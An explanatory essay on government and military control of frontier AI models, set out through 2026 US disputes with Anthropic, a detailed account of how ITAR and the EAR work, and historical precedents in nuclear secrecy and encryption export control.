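# Government and military control of the most capable AI systems, and the role of ITAR

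## What does it mean for a government to control an AI system?

Government control of an AI system means that a state, and not only the company that made the system, decides what happens to it. The state may decide who owns the system, who may use it, or whether the armed forces can use it for purposes the company objects to. The subject became pressing in 2026, when the United States government clashed twice with Anthropic, an American AI company, once over the military's use of its models and once over foreigners' access to them. Both disputes raise the older question of whether private companies can keep control of a technology once a government considers it dangerous.

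### Frontier models and who builds them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for models that can perform many kinds of task in many settings. The same model may write computer code, answer expert questions in chemistry and summarise a contract. This breadth makes control awkward, because the skill that helps a defender find a flaw in software also helps an attacker.

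"Frontier" is a relative term, so a government that wants special rules for frontier models has to define which models qualify. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump gave the Secretaries of the Treasury, War and Commerce 60 days to do this. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) reports that they were to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to fix the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

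Private companies build almost all of these systems. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, a wider group than frontier models. The United States produced 59 notable models that year and China produced 35. The most capable models are also the least transparent. For several of the largest, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the developers no longer disclose the model's size, the amount of training data or the length of training. An official who wants to know what such a model can do has to ask the company or test the model.

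Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that public money and public research drove earlier American work on nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. By contrast, the US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The figures cover different years and leave out military spending, but no plausible correction would close the gap. A government that wants control of frontier AI therefore has to acquire that control from someone else.

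### Weights and remote access

A trained model is, for practical purposes, a file containing the model weights, the billions of numbers that the model learned in training. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that anyone with this file and enough computing power can run a copy. They no longer need the developer and can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot switch off their copy.

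Most users have remote access to a model rather than a copy of its weights. A user's request travels over the internet to the developer's computers, which run the model and send back an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay about one of Anthropic's models, stresses that such a user sees neither the weights nor the model's architecture nor its source code. The developer, or a government with power over the developer, can filter requests, keep records, close an account or withdraw the model altogether.

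Remote access also carries risks. Just Security, a journal of national security law and policy, gives the example of a user in a restricted country who tries to get an American model to write code for a missile guidance system. That user doesn't need a copy of the model's weights. Remote access can also leak part of the model's ability through distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has said that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek, a Chinese company, have extracted capabilities from its models by questioning them systematically. A developer who discovers either practice can stop it, but no one can stop the use of stolen weights.

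Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and once copies of these open-weight models are in circulation, neither the developer nor a government can recall them. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the most capable open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). If that gap holds and developers keep publishing weights, a government that restricts a cyber capability by giving orders to one company may delay its spread by only months.

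### Five things a government can control

Debate about state control tends to focus only on nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership of a company or its assets. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the term obscures as much as it clarifies, and that it is more precise to ask who has custody of a system, who may release it, who gets access and who makes the final decisions. For frontier models, it helps to distinguish five things a government could control.

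Ownership is the most familiar form of control. Owners receive the profits and, with a large enough share, appoint the managers. The US government has taken a stake in the chip maker Intel, and in early June 2026 President Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading AI companies. A small stake may bring very little control, however, because a minority shareholder does not normally decide which customers a company serves.

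A government can also control the direction of research: which models a company trains next, how much computing power it uses to train them, and how much effort goes into safety. It does not have to own anything to do this. The Chinese state can steer research in many ways, including through the allocation of computing power, government purchasing and national plans. The Cairo Review calls the result "state steering".

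A government can also control who may use a model. It might exclude people by nationality, require proof of identity, or limit a dangerous capability to a list of trusted organisations. Control over release determines whether a company may put a model on the market when it judges the model ready or must wait for an official to agree. The executive order of 2 June left that decision with the companies. It rejected a licensing system and set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to a new model for 30 days before release.

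Companies and governments have quarrelled most openly over control of military use. Anthropic supplied its models for national security work but ruled out their use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits. The government here wants the freedom to use a product as it sees fit within the law, so a company can deny it that freedom by declining to sell on those terms.

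A state can hold one of these powers without the others. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The government owned no part of the company, did not direct its research, and was still in court with it over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist the company. The example also shows that the five objects can overlap, since an order about users led Anthropic to take two products off the market.

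### From voluntary agreement to seizure

Control also comes in degrees. The table lists them roughly from lightest to heaviest and shows what the company can still do under each.

| Degree | What the state does | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Tests a model before release, because the company allows it | Stop cooperating |
| Duty to report | Demands test results or details of large computing clusters | Release the model anyway |
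| Licensing | Forbids a release, an export or a class of users until it grants permission | Apply, wait or sue |
| Contract terms | Sets conditions as a customer | Turn down the business |
| State-run project | Gathers the computing power for frontier training under its own direction | Join the project or give up frontier training |
| Seizure | Takes ownership of the company or its assets | Claim compensation |

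The United States has already tried several of these forms of control. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It required developers of powerful models to report their safety tests and large computing clusters. President Trump later revoked the order. Officials would have learned a good deal from the reports, but the reporting requirement alone did not let them stop a release.

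The boundaries are less firm than a table suggests. An agreement may be voluntary in name only. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to their models and consultation before big launches, regardless of the executive order's text. The force of contract terms depends on how badly the company needs the contract. A developer with a handful of government customers can refuse the terms, but one that relies on the state for secure facilities, chips and electricity is much less able to.

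A government can also run an AI project without seizing companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a case in which the US government creates a single project, under its direct control, to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. By monopolising the necessary computing power, the government could in practice prevent anyone else from training a frontier model, the work that made the AI companies important, while leaving those companies with their legal owners.

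Many writers use "soft nationalisation" for the middle of this range, where the state increasingly controls a company through rules, contracts and pressure without owning it. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes government control of AI, instead uses "soft" for equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, and "hard" for outright government ownership. A government that owns no shares in a company but approves its every release has gone a long way towards soft nationalisation in the usual sense, but has not begun it in R Street's. The usual sense better describes who controls the company.

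The Cairo Review predicts that the US government will increase its control in stages. It would first gain information, then grant conditional permission, then draw the companies into military and intelligence work. Seizure would be a last resort, after a crisis or if the earlier stages fail. This is a reasonable forecast of the general direction, but governments can skip stages. The US government did so in June 2026, when it went from a voluntary scheme to a compulsory licence for one company in ten days.

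### ITAR and the EAR

American law divides export control mainly between two departments. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the weapons, related information and related services on the U.S. Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), best known for covering dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. eCFR's *Relation to regulations of other agencies*, part of the official online text of ITAR, sets out this division. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) explains that munitions fall under the Arms Export Control Act and dual-use goods under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR also cover purely civilian items and some purely military ones that do not warrant control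 under ITAR, according to BIS's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*.

The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models used the EAR, not ITAR. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives two legal grounds for it: a section of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging technologies and a provision of the EAR on foreign military intelligence. The two regimes are easy to confuse, and the public argument over the order added to the confusion. Fortune (2026) quoted a cybersecurity researcher, Peter Girnus, who said that a company which describes its product as "a munition in every press release" will eventually find a government that believes it. Legally, a munition is an item on the State Department's list, and the Commerce Department's letter did not add Anthropic's models to that list. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce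 Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records that Commerce ended the order on 30 June.

### Two versions of the claim that state control is inevitable

The claim that governments will inevitably take control of dangerous AI can mean two things. The strong version is that once a technology becomes dangerous enough, the state always ends up owning it or running its development, whatever its private owners want. The weak version is that the company may stay private and profitable, but the government always gets its way when they disagree about who may use the technology, when to release it or what the military may do with it.

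The strong and weak forms of the claim require different evidence to refute. One clear case of a dangerous technology that remained privately owned and directed would refute the strong form. The weak form is harder to refute, but it could be true merely because governments regulate nearly every industry in some way. "Decisive" therefore has to mean more than the existence of rules. A company that needs permission for each release has given up a great deal of control, far more than one that files reports and releases its models on schedule.

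The Cairo Review rejects the strong form for now and comes close to accepting the weak one. It judges that the United States is not near formal nationalisation, that soft nationalisation is already under way, and that the real contest is over who has the authority to decide when a model is safe enough to release. Segal is less sure how that contest will end. He thinks the question of whether firms or the state should govern AI is still open, and he describes technology companies whose power is becoming comparable in some respects to that of countries. If that trend continued, even the weak form could fail.

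The weak form makes a claim about "states", but it could turn out to be wrong about most governments other than those of the United States and China. By Segal's figures, as of May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's performance in the clusters of specialised chips that train and run AI models, and China had 15%. The US government can give orders to Anthropic, and the Chinese government can give orders to DeepSeek. A government in Europe or South America can regulate what such companies sell on its territory, but it cannot make them keep a model available. When Fable 5 became unavailable in June, users in those countries lost access too.

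## How does ITAR work, and how does it shape defence work?

American defence companies already operate under something close to the weak form of state control. They own their technology and keep their profits, but the State Department decides which foreigners may buy a product, study its drawings or learn to repair it. ITAR sets the rules for those decisions, in parts 120 to 130 of Title 22 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

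### The Arms Export Control Act

ITAR rests on section 38 of the Arms Export Control Act, which authorises the President to control trade in "defense articles and defense services" and to decide what counts as one (CustomsMobile, *Control of arms exports and imports*). The President has delegated these powers to the Secretary of State, and the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) exercises them day to day. No one may export a listed item without a licence unless the regulations make an exception. US government agencies don't need a licence when they export for their own official use, according to the text of the statute on FindLaw.

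Companies have little recourse in court against a licensing decision. Under eCFR's *General Policies and Processes*, the part of ITAR that governs procedure, export licensing is a "highly discretionary" foreign affairs function. The State Department therefore treats it as exempt from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. The department relies on a similar exemption when it changes the rules without first asking for public comment.

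ITAR gives the government limited powers. A company may share technical data with a US person inside the United States without seeking permission, and ITAR does not require it to sell to the Pentagon or dictate which products it develops. Of the five things a government can control, ITAR mainly covers who may use a technology.

### What is on the Munitions List

The U.S. Munitions List has 21 categories, including ammunition, aircraft, military electronics and underwater vessels. A category usually lists finished products first, then major systems and parts, then the technical data and services directly related to them. An asterisk marks significant military equipment, which warrants special controls because of its military usefulness.

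According to eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*, the State Department may treat an item as a defence article if it fits an entry on the US Munitions List or performs as well as something that does. An item that fits no entry must come under ITAR if it gives "a critical military or intelligence advantage" that warrants such control. Category XXI holds these items until officials write a proper entry for them, so the department can act on a new technology before rewriting the list. The buyer's intended use, military or civilian, is not by itself a factor.

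The State Department applied this test to large underwater drones in August 2025. Its rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), added to the list of controlled items uncrewed vessels above 3,000 pounds that can operate without human involvement for more than 24 hours or 70 nautical miles. Several companies objected that such vessels, including some models from the Norwegian manufacturer Kongsberg, are used for oceanographic research and in the oil and gas industry. The department agreed but kept the entry because a vessel of that size could carry torpedoes or mines after its sale. It also created a licence exemption for certain research and commercial work.

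Under the same rule, parts for the F-47, a new American fighter, will stay on the list after the aircraft enters production. The rule also removed lead-free birdshot, which has no particular military value, and some equipment that protects satellite navigation from jamming, because civilian navigation needs that protection too. The State Department (2025) had begun the revision with an interim rule in January. In *Recent ITAR Amendments Expand the U.S. Munitions List and Signal Further Expansion*, Stagg (2025) counted changes to 15 of the 21 categories.

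Several changes in 2026 shortened the US Munitions List. The State Department (2026) removed silencers for semi-automatic and non-automatic firearms from 20 November. Another State Department rule that year, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, removed certain modified civil aircraft that carry equipment to help them survive an attack. A broader review was open for comment until 30 November. It aims to confine the list to the most sensitive items, according to PolicyRisk's *US, UK, Australia Simplify Defense Item Trade Exemptions*.

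### How a company works out whether ITAR applies

A company normally makes the first decision about how to classify its product, following the regulation's "order of review". It uses the product's general character to pick a category on the US Munitions List, then looks for an entry that matches the product's features and functions. An entry that names the product takes precedence over a catch-all entry, which covers unnamed parts and software if they are "specially designed" for something on the list.

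That phrase has a technical meaning. CustomsMobile, which also republishes ITAR's definitions, gives two ways to meet it. A product is specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that the entry describes. So is any part, accessory or software for use in or with a defence article. Because this would sweep in almost everything inside a missile, the definition then releases some items:

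- screws, springs, wire and similar hardware
- parts that match, in function and form, a part already in production for an unlisted product
- items that the company developed for general use, or for both listed and unlisted products.

A part can come off the list because of the purpose it was developed for, but not because of how a buyer intends to use it. A company that relies on this original purpose must prove it with documents from the time of development, such as marketing plans or contracts. A listed part normally stays controlled when it is built into an unlisted product. For example, a manufacturer that puts a listed sensor in a civilian aircraft still needs the State Department's approval to export the sensor with the aircraft.

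When it is unclear whether ITAR covers a product, a company can ask the State Department to decide by filing a commodity jurisdiction request. The request describes the product's form, function and performance, and the history of its design and use. The department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) consults the Defense and Commerce Departments and must give a preliminary response within 10 working days. If there is no final decision after 45 days, the company can ask for faster treatment. It can appeal a decision only within the State Department, first to a Deputy Assistant Secretary, who has 30 days to answer, and then to the Assistant Secretary.

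### Why a conversation can be an export

ITAR covers far more than crates at a port. The table gives the main definitions, with a listed military radar as the example.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defence article | An item or technical data on the Munitions List, including recognisable unfinished parts | The radar, or a half-finished casting that is clearly part of it |
| Technical data | Information required to design, make, operate, repair, test or modify a defence article, and software directly related to one | Circuit drawings, test instructions, source code |
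| Defence service | Helping or training a foreign person to design, make, repair or use a defence article, or giving them technical data | Teaching a foreign air force to maintain the radar |
| Export | Sending a defence article out of the United States, or performing a defence service for a foreign person anywhere | Emailing the drawings to a supplier in Germany |
| Deemed export | Releasing technical data to a foreign person inside the United States | Showing the drawings to a foreign colleague in Texas |
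| Re-export | Sending a defence article from one foreign country to another | The German supplier forwards the drawings to France |

ITAR defines "release" broadly. Technical data is released to a foreign person who learns it by inspecting a machine or hears it in conversation. A password that opens encrypted technical data counts as "access information", and a company needs authorisation before giving a foreign person the password.

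A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The term also covers foreign governments and companies not organised to do business in the United States. A deemed export counts as an export to every country where the recipient has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. Showing a drawing to a German engineer who was once an Iranian citizen is therefore an export to both Germany and Iran.

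### Registration, licences and barred countries

Anyone in the United States in the business of making or exporting defence articles, or providing defence services, must register with the DDTC, with limited exceptions. Doing any of these once is enough to require registration, and a manufacturer must register even if it never exports. The company also needs an "empowered official", a US person in its management who signs the licence applications. This official must be free to investigate a proposed export and refuse to sign without facing retaliation.

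A licence permits a specific export. For continuing cooperation, companies use agreements that the DDTC approves in advance. A technical assistance agreement lets an American company provide defence services or disclose technical data, and a manufacturing licence agreement lets a foreign partner make the article abroad. The foreign recipient needs approval to send the article to another country or give it to a new user. The State Department monitors what happens to exports after delivery through its Blue Lantern programme, and a bad result can lead it to deny future licences to the companies involved.

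The State Department may revoke a licence without prior notice whenever it considers this advisable for national security or foreign policy. It gives reasons only as far as those interests permit, and the company has 30 days to ask for reconsideration. The department may also refuse a licence if the applicant is ineligible to contract with a US government agency, so a company that becomes ineligible for government contracts may lose its export licences too.

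American policy is to deny almost all licences for the countries listed in section 126.1 of ITAR. Caltech's *DDTC Country Policies and Embargoes* lists these countries, which include China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela. The details differ by country, and the list changes with foreign policy. Caltech's list still includes Syria, but Hadawe's *US revises defense trade policy toward Syria, ending blanket denial policy* (2026) reported on 1 October that Washington had lifted its comprehensive policy of denial. Because of the deemed export rule, such a change affects recruitment in the United States as well as trade.

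### What ITAR leaves out

Technical data excludes information in the public domain, meaning published information that anyone can get from bookshops, libraries, patent offices or open conferences. It also excludes the general principles of science, mathematics and engineering that schools and universities commonly teach. ITAR therefore doesn't control a radar textbook, even if the book would help someone design a radar.

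Fundamental research is also exempt, which means basic and applied research at accredited American universities, where scientists ordinarily publish and share the results. A university loses the exemption if it accepts restrictions on publication or takes government money that comes with controls on access to the results. The definition mentions only institutions of higher learning, so a company laboratory doing the same experiments cannot rely on it.

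Encrypted data has its own rule. Sending, taking or storing unclassified technical data is not an export if all of the following hold:

- the data stays encrypted all the way from sender to intended recipient
- the encryption meets a US government standard or is at least as strong as AES-128, a widely used method
- nobody gives a third party the means to decrypt it
- nobody sends it from a barred country, or deliberately sends it to one or stores it there.

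The intended recipient of the encrypted data must be the sender, a US person in the United States, or someone authorised to receive it. An American company can therefore keep an encrypted backup on a server in Ireland, but it needs a licence to give the key to the server's Irish administrator.

Australia and the United Kingdom have a broader exemption, whose final form appears in the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), a rule of 30 December. Registered American companies can trade most defence articles and services without a licence with the two governments and with approved companies in the two countries, known as Authorized Users. There were more than 700 of these companies by the end of 2025. Items on the Excluded Technology List still need a licence. So does the onward transfer of an article to a fourth country, unless another exemption applies.

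More partners may soon get easier export terms under ITAR. Fleet White, a State Department official, said on 3 December 2026 that he expected to start issuing general licences in earnest the following month, according to The Korea Daily's *ITAR general license* (2026). A general licence approves certain products for certain trusted partners in advance. South Korea hopes to benefit, especially in shipbuilding. The department has also proposed cutting its review period for ordinary licences from 60 days to 50. These changes would speed up trade with allies, but the department would still decide which allies and products qualify.

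### Daily life in a defence company

Most ITAR compliance work happens inside companies rather than at borders. Companies usually write a technology control plan, an internal document that records which projects involve controlled information, where that information is kept and who may see it. The plan also covers training and the supervision of visitors. It is meant to prevent accidental exports, which are easy to make under ITAR's definitions.

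Under ITAR, before assigning someone to a project, a company finds out whether they are a US person and, if not, every nationality they have held. Managers may have to divide a team, with foreign engineers on a civilian product and US persons on its military version, even when the two groups could help each other. Some employers reserve all ITAR-controlled work for citizens. ITAR provides no basis for this, because permanent residents and refugees also count as US persons. Classified work differs because the rules on security clearances also apply.

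Companies normally keep controlled files on a separate network. They have to consider who maintains that network as well as who uses it, because a system administrator with the right password can open the files. For the same reason, cloud providers sell special regions with servers that are located in the United States and run by US persons. The encryption rule makes ordinary cloud storage lawful, but a cloud service usually has to decrypt data to run calculations on it, and the company can then no longer rely on the rule.

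A foreign customer on a factory tour may learn technical data by looking at a machine, so the host checks visitors' nationalities beforehand, plans the route and covers equipment. Staff also check their slides for technical data before an international meeting. An engineer who flies abroad with technical data on a laptop has exported it, even if nobody else sees it, unless the data is encrypted in the way ITAR requires.

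These precautions take time and keep capable people away from work they could do. They also depend on the original classification being right. If a company wrongly concludes that a piece of software is not on the list, it will put the software on an open network, and the later precautions will not cover it.

### Penalties

Civil liability is strict, so the State Department can fine a company for an honest mistake. For most violations, the maximum fine is $1,271,078 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater (State Department, *Department of State 2025 Civil Monetary Penalties Inflationary Adjustment*, 2025). Agencies normally raise such limits each January, but the White House budget director cancelled the 2026 increase because a government shutdown had prevented the collection of the necessary price data (Vought, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*,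 2026). Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* confirms that the freeze includes ITAR.

A violation is a crime only if it is wilful. The Arms Export Control Act allows a fine of up to $1 million for each criminal violation, up to 20 years in prison, or both. The department can also debar an offender, which generally shuts that person or company out of the arms trade.

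Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$36 million penalty compliance measures imposed for export violations* describes a settlement with the department in which an American company agreed to pay $36 million for 116 violations. The company had sent technical data to China without permission, broken the conditions of several authorisations and failed to report changes to its registration. It had disclosed all of the violations itself. The penalty averaged about $310,000 per violation, roughly a quarter of the current basic maximum.

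The other settlement was also for $36 million and covered 104 violations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$36 million penalty for export violations* reports that these included unauthorised exports of technical data to several countries and of articles classed as significant military equipment. The company had voluntarily disclosed all but one of the violations, and it accepted a 36-month consent agreement. ITAR strongly encourages self-reporting, but in these cases the companies still received large fines.

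### Category XI(b) and intelligence software

Most of the Munitions List describes hardware and the data that goes with it. Paragraph (b) of Category XI, military electronics, comes closest to covering data-analysing software in general. It covers systems, equipment and software "specially designed for intelligence purposes" that collect, monitor or exploit signals in the electromagnetic spectrum, or "analyze and produce information from" them. A program that sorts intercepted radio traffic to locate enemy units would be an example.

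The reference to analysis is formally temporary. When the State Department rewrote Category XI in 2014, it meant to leave the scope of this paragraph unchanged. It later realised that exporters might read the new wording as excluding some intelligence-analysis software, so in July 2015 it restored the older wording for about six months. It has renewed the measure ever since. The latest extension, in the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026), took effect on 30 August 2026 and runs until 30 August 2028. If the department then lets it lapse, the paragraph will lose both the words about analysis and its express mention of software.

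The paragraph covers software only if it concerns the electromagnetic spectrum and was specially designed for intelligence purposes. An ordinary statistics program is not covered just because an intelligence agency buys a copy. Still, the department has kept a temporary fix in place for eleven years, which shows how easily it can keep software under control while it looks for a permanent rule.

### A foreign engineer and a military radar

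Suppose an American firm writes signal-processing software that separates aircraft echoes from noise in a military radar, and the software has a bug. The firm knows an engineer who could fix it, but she is an Indian citizen working in California on a temporary visa.

The firm first has to classify the software. If the radar matches an entry in Category XI, software directly related to it is technical data. Paragraph (b) probably doesn't apply, since the radar is for finding aircraft, not intelligence work. A standard mathematical routine copied from a textbook is still in the public domain, but the code that adapts it to this radar is not. If the firm originally developed the program for weather radars as well, and has the documents to prove it, it may be able to argue that ITAR does not apply. In that case it would be wise to file a commodity jurisdiction request before showing her anything.

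If ITAR does apply, letting the engineer read the source code would be a deemed export to India and to any other country whose citizenship she has held, because she is a foreign person. Explaining to her over the telephone how the radar filters its signals would have the same effect. The rules apply even though she is the one helping, because the firm must give her technical data to get her help, and giving technical data to a foreign person is itself a defence service.

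The firm therefore needs permission before she starts. It must be registered with the DDTC, and its empowered official must sign the application. If the firm is hiring her, it usually applies for a licence that covers her employment and describes the data she will see. If she works for a company in India, a technical assistance agreement between the two companies fits better. Either way, the bug may go unfixed for weeks. If she had ever held Iranian citizenship, the DDTC would probably refuse the application.

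Being British would not automatically make an engineer easier to hire, because the exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom depends on who the parties are and where the transfer takes place. The firm could send the code to an approved company in Britain if the software is not on the Excluded Technology List, and an engineer there could work on it if the exemption's other conditions are met. The firm could not use the exemption to show the code to a British visitor at its own office who has no connection with an approved company.

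The firm may be able to avoid the licence by asking a US person to reproduce the bug in a small program that uses only textbook methods and invented data, then giving that program to the Indian engineer. This works only if the program reveals nothing that someone would need to design or operate the radar. If the bug appears only with the radar's real settings, the firm must get a licence or find a US person to fix it.

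## Were earlier dangerous technologies brought under state control?

ITAR mostly leaves weapons technology in private hands and controls who may receive it. People who expect the state to own the most dangerous AI are often thinking of the atomic bomb, which the US government developed, owned and kept secret. The bomb is the best evidence for their view, but it is one case. A fair test must also include technologies that officials considered dangerous and then failed to control or decided to release, because looking only at technologies that states took over would suggest that they always do so. Encryption software and commercial satellites both qualify, because the US government listed them as munitions.

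### Nuclear weapons

Scientists were the first to restrict nuclear information. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the physicist Leo Szilard began asking colleagues in February 1939 to withhold papers on nuclear fission because he feared Germany would use them to build a bomb. The effort stalled that year, partly because of poor communication with the leading French researcher. In April 1940, an admiral at a meeting of the government's uranium committee suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, since the government would do nothing. By June, a National Research Council committee was reviewing fission papers before publication.

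This voluntary censorship may have affected the war. One withheld paper reported a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, ruled out graphite and relied on heavy water, but never had enough of it.

The US Army took over atomic bomb development in 1942 and ran it as the Manhattan Project. The project's secrecy rules covered soldiers, officials and, for the first time in the United States, many employees of private companies and universities. Staff learned only what they needed for their own tasks.

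The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made state control permanent after the war, providing for "Government control of the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material". A civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army. The act also created a category of information, Restricted Data, that covered nearly everything about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power. According to Quist, Restricted Data, unlike all other classified information, is "born classified" (secret from the moment it exists, without any decision by an official) and can come from private work that the government neither owns nor controls.

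Congress had started with a milder bill, first drafted by Senator McMahon in December 1945, that left basic research free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators found the two hard to separate, and early in 1946 they learned that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets in the United States and Canada. *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the nuclear secrecy blog Restricted Data, dates the strict secrecy clause to committee work in April 1946. It also describes a rival plan, published by the State Department, that relied on physical control of nuclear materials instead of secrecy.

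Public funding of the technology helped the case for state control. Byron Miller, who had a large part in writing the law, defended its patent rules, which gave the government ownership of atomic inventions. According to Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, he argued that the rules served the public interest in a field "developed entirely at taxpayers' expense".

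The full government monopoly ended when the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to build and run reactors under licence, although they could not own the nuclear fuel until Congress changed the law in 1964. Private contractors have also long worked on American nuclear weapons, but the government owns the weapons and decides which to build.

In 1979 the government tried to enforce the secrecy rule against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The article's author had assembled it from unclassified sources. A federal judge blocked publication for several months, and the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The case ended as moot, without a definitive ruling, according to the encyclopaedia article *Born secret*.

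Secrecy was probably the weakest part of nuclear control. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, three years after the Atomic Energy Act restricted nuclear information. The number of nuclear-armed states stayed small largely because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make and require large plants that other governments can find. Readers of the 1979 article in The Progressive on hydrogen bomb design still lacked these materials.

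### Encryption becomes a munition

Encryption turns data into a form that only someone with the right key can read. Governments had a monopoly on cryptography in the mid-twentieth century, according to *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. *Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, describes how this changed in the 1970s, when American businesses saw the value of networked computers and academics began studying cryptography seriously.

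The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to slow the academics down. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) gives two examples. An NSA employee unofficially warned a professional body for engineers that a conference talk by Stanford researchers could violate export law. The researchers consulted Stanford's lawyers and gave the talk anyway. The agency also imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by a University of Wisconsin professor.

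ITAR treated encryption software as a munition, so people who wrote it risked prosecution. Federal prosecutors investigated Philip Zimmermann for illegal export after his free encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), spread around the world over the internet. He maintained that he had not put it online. Prosecutors dropped the investigation in January 1996, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted* reported that critics of the prosecution pointed out that anyone could lawfully send the same code abroad on paper. They also thought the law was unenforceable because the technology was already circulating worldwide.

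### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 over an encryption program called Snuffle. He had written it partly to show that it was absurd for ITAR to control encryption software but not one-way hash functions, which are mathematical routines that are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. Snuffle could turn such a function into an encryption system. When Bernstein asked whether he could publish, the State Department said he needed a licence for the source code (the program as humans write and read it), a set of instructions in English, and even his academic paper. It dropped its claim about the paper only after he sued.

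In December 1996 a district court held that ITAR's licensing of encryption was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Three weeks earlier, President Clinton had ordered that control of non-military encryption move to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein also had to challenge that department's export rules, the EAR. He won again, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

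The appeals court first had to decide whether source code is speech. It found that cryptographers use code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The judges rejected the government's argument that code is different because it can control a machine. They said speech does not lose its constitutional protection by also being functional.

The court then found that the licensing system lacked adequate limits. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. There was no deadline once they referred an application to the president, and no court could review a refusal. But the ruling covered only source code, and the judges gave no opinion on object code, the form that a computer runs directly.

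Bernstein's victory did not last either. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew its 1999 opinion. The government changed the rules again before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to the trial judge. That judge had earlier ruled in Bernstein's favour but held in 2003 that he no longer had standing to sue. Because the 1999 opinion was withdrawn, it does not bind any court, although its reasoning is still worth reading.

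Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on his course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but said the electronic version would need a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it. It left the lower court to decide that question under the new export rules. This ruling was never withdrawn, unlike the one in *Bernstein*, but it gives the government considerably more room to restrict code than *Bernstein* did.

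Other judges ruled the opposite way. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* found that the outcome generally depended on whether a court saw the software as mainly expressive or mainly functional. Camp adds in *Code as Speech* that a third case, Karn, also went back to a lower court because the law had changed. The government avoided a final ruling on whether it could license encryption at all by repeatedly loosening its rules.

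### Why encryption control failed

The controls were already failing before the lawsuits added pressure. Foreign companies sold comparable products under weaker rules, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon*. The American restrictions therefore hurt American sellers without keeping encryption from foreign buyers. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* adds that the rules concentrated on international borders. Border checks are better suited to physical goods than to software, which can be copied abroad while the original stays in the country.

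Civilian demand made the controls hard to maintain. Banks and online shops needed encryption, and so did their foreign customers. In September 1999 the government conceded that its rules did not suit the internet economy, and in January 2000 it published looser ones. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) reports that the industry saw these as a victory after a long struggle. Further changes that October eased exports to 23 countries, including the members of the European Union.

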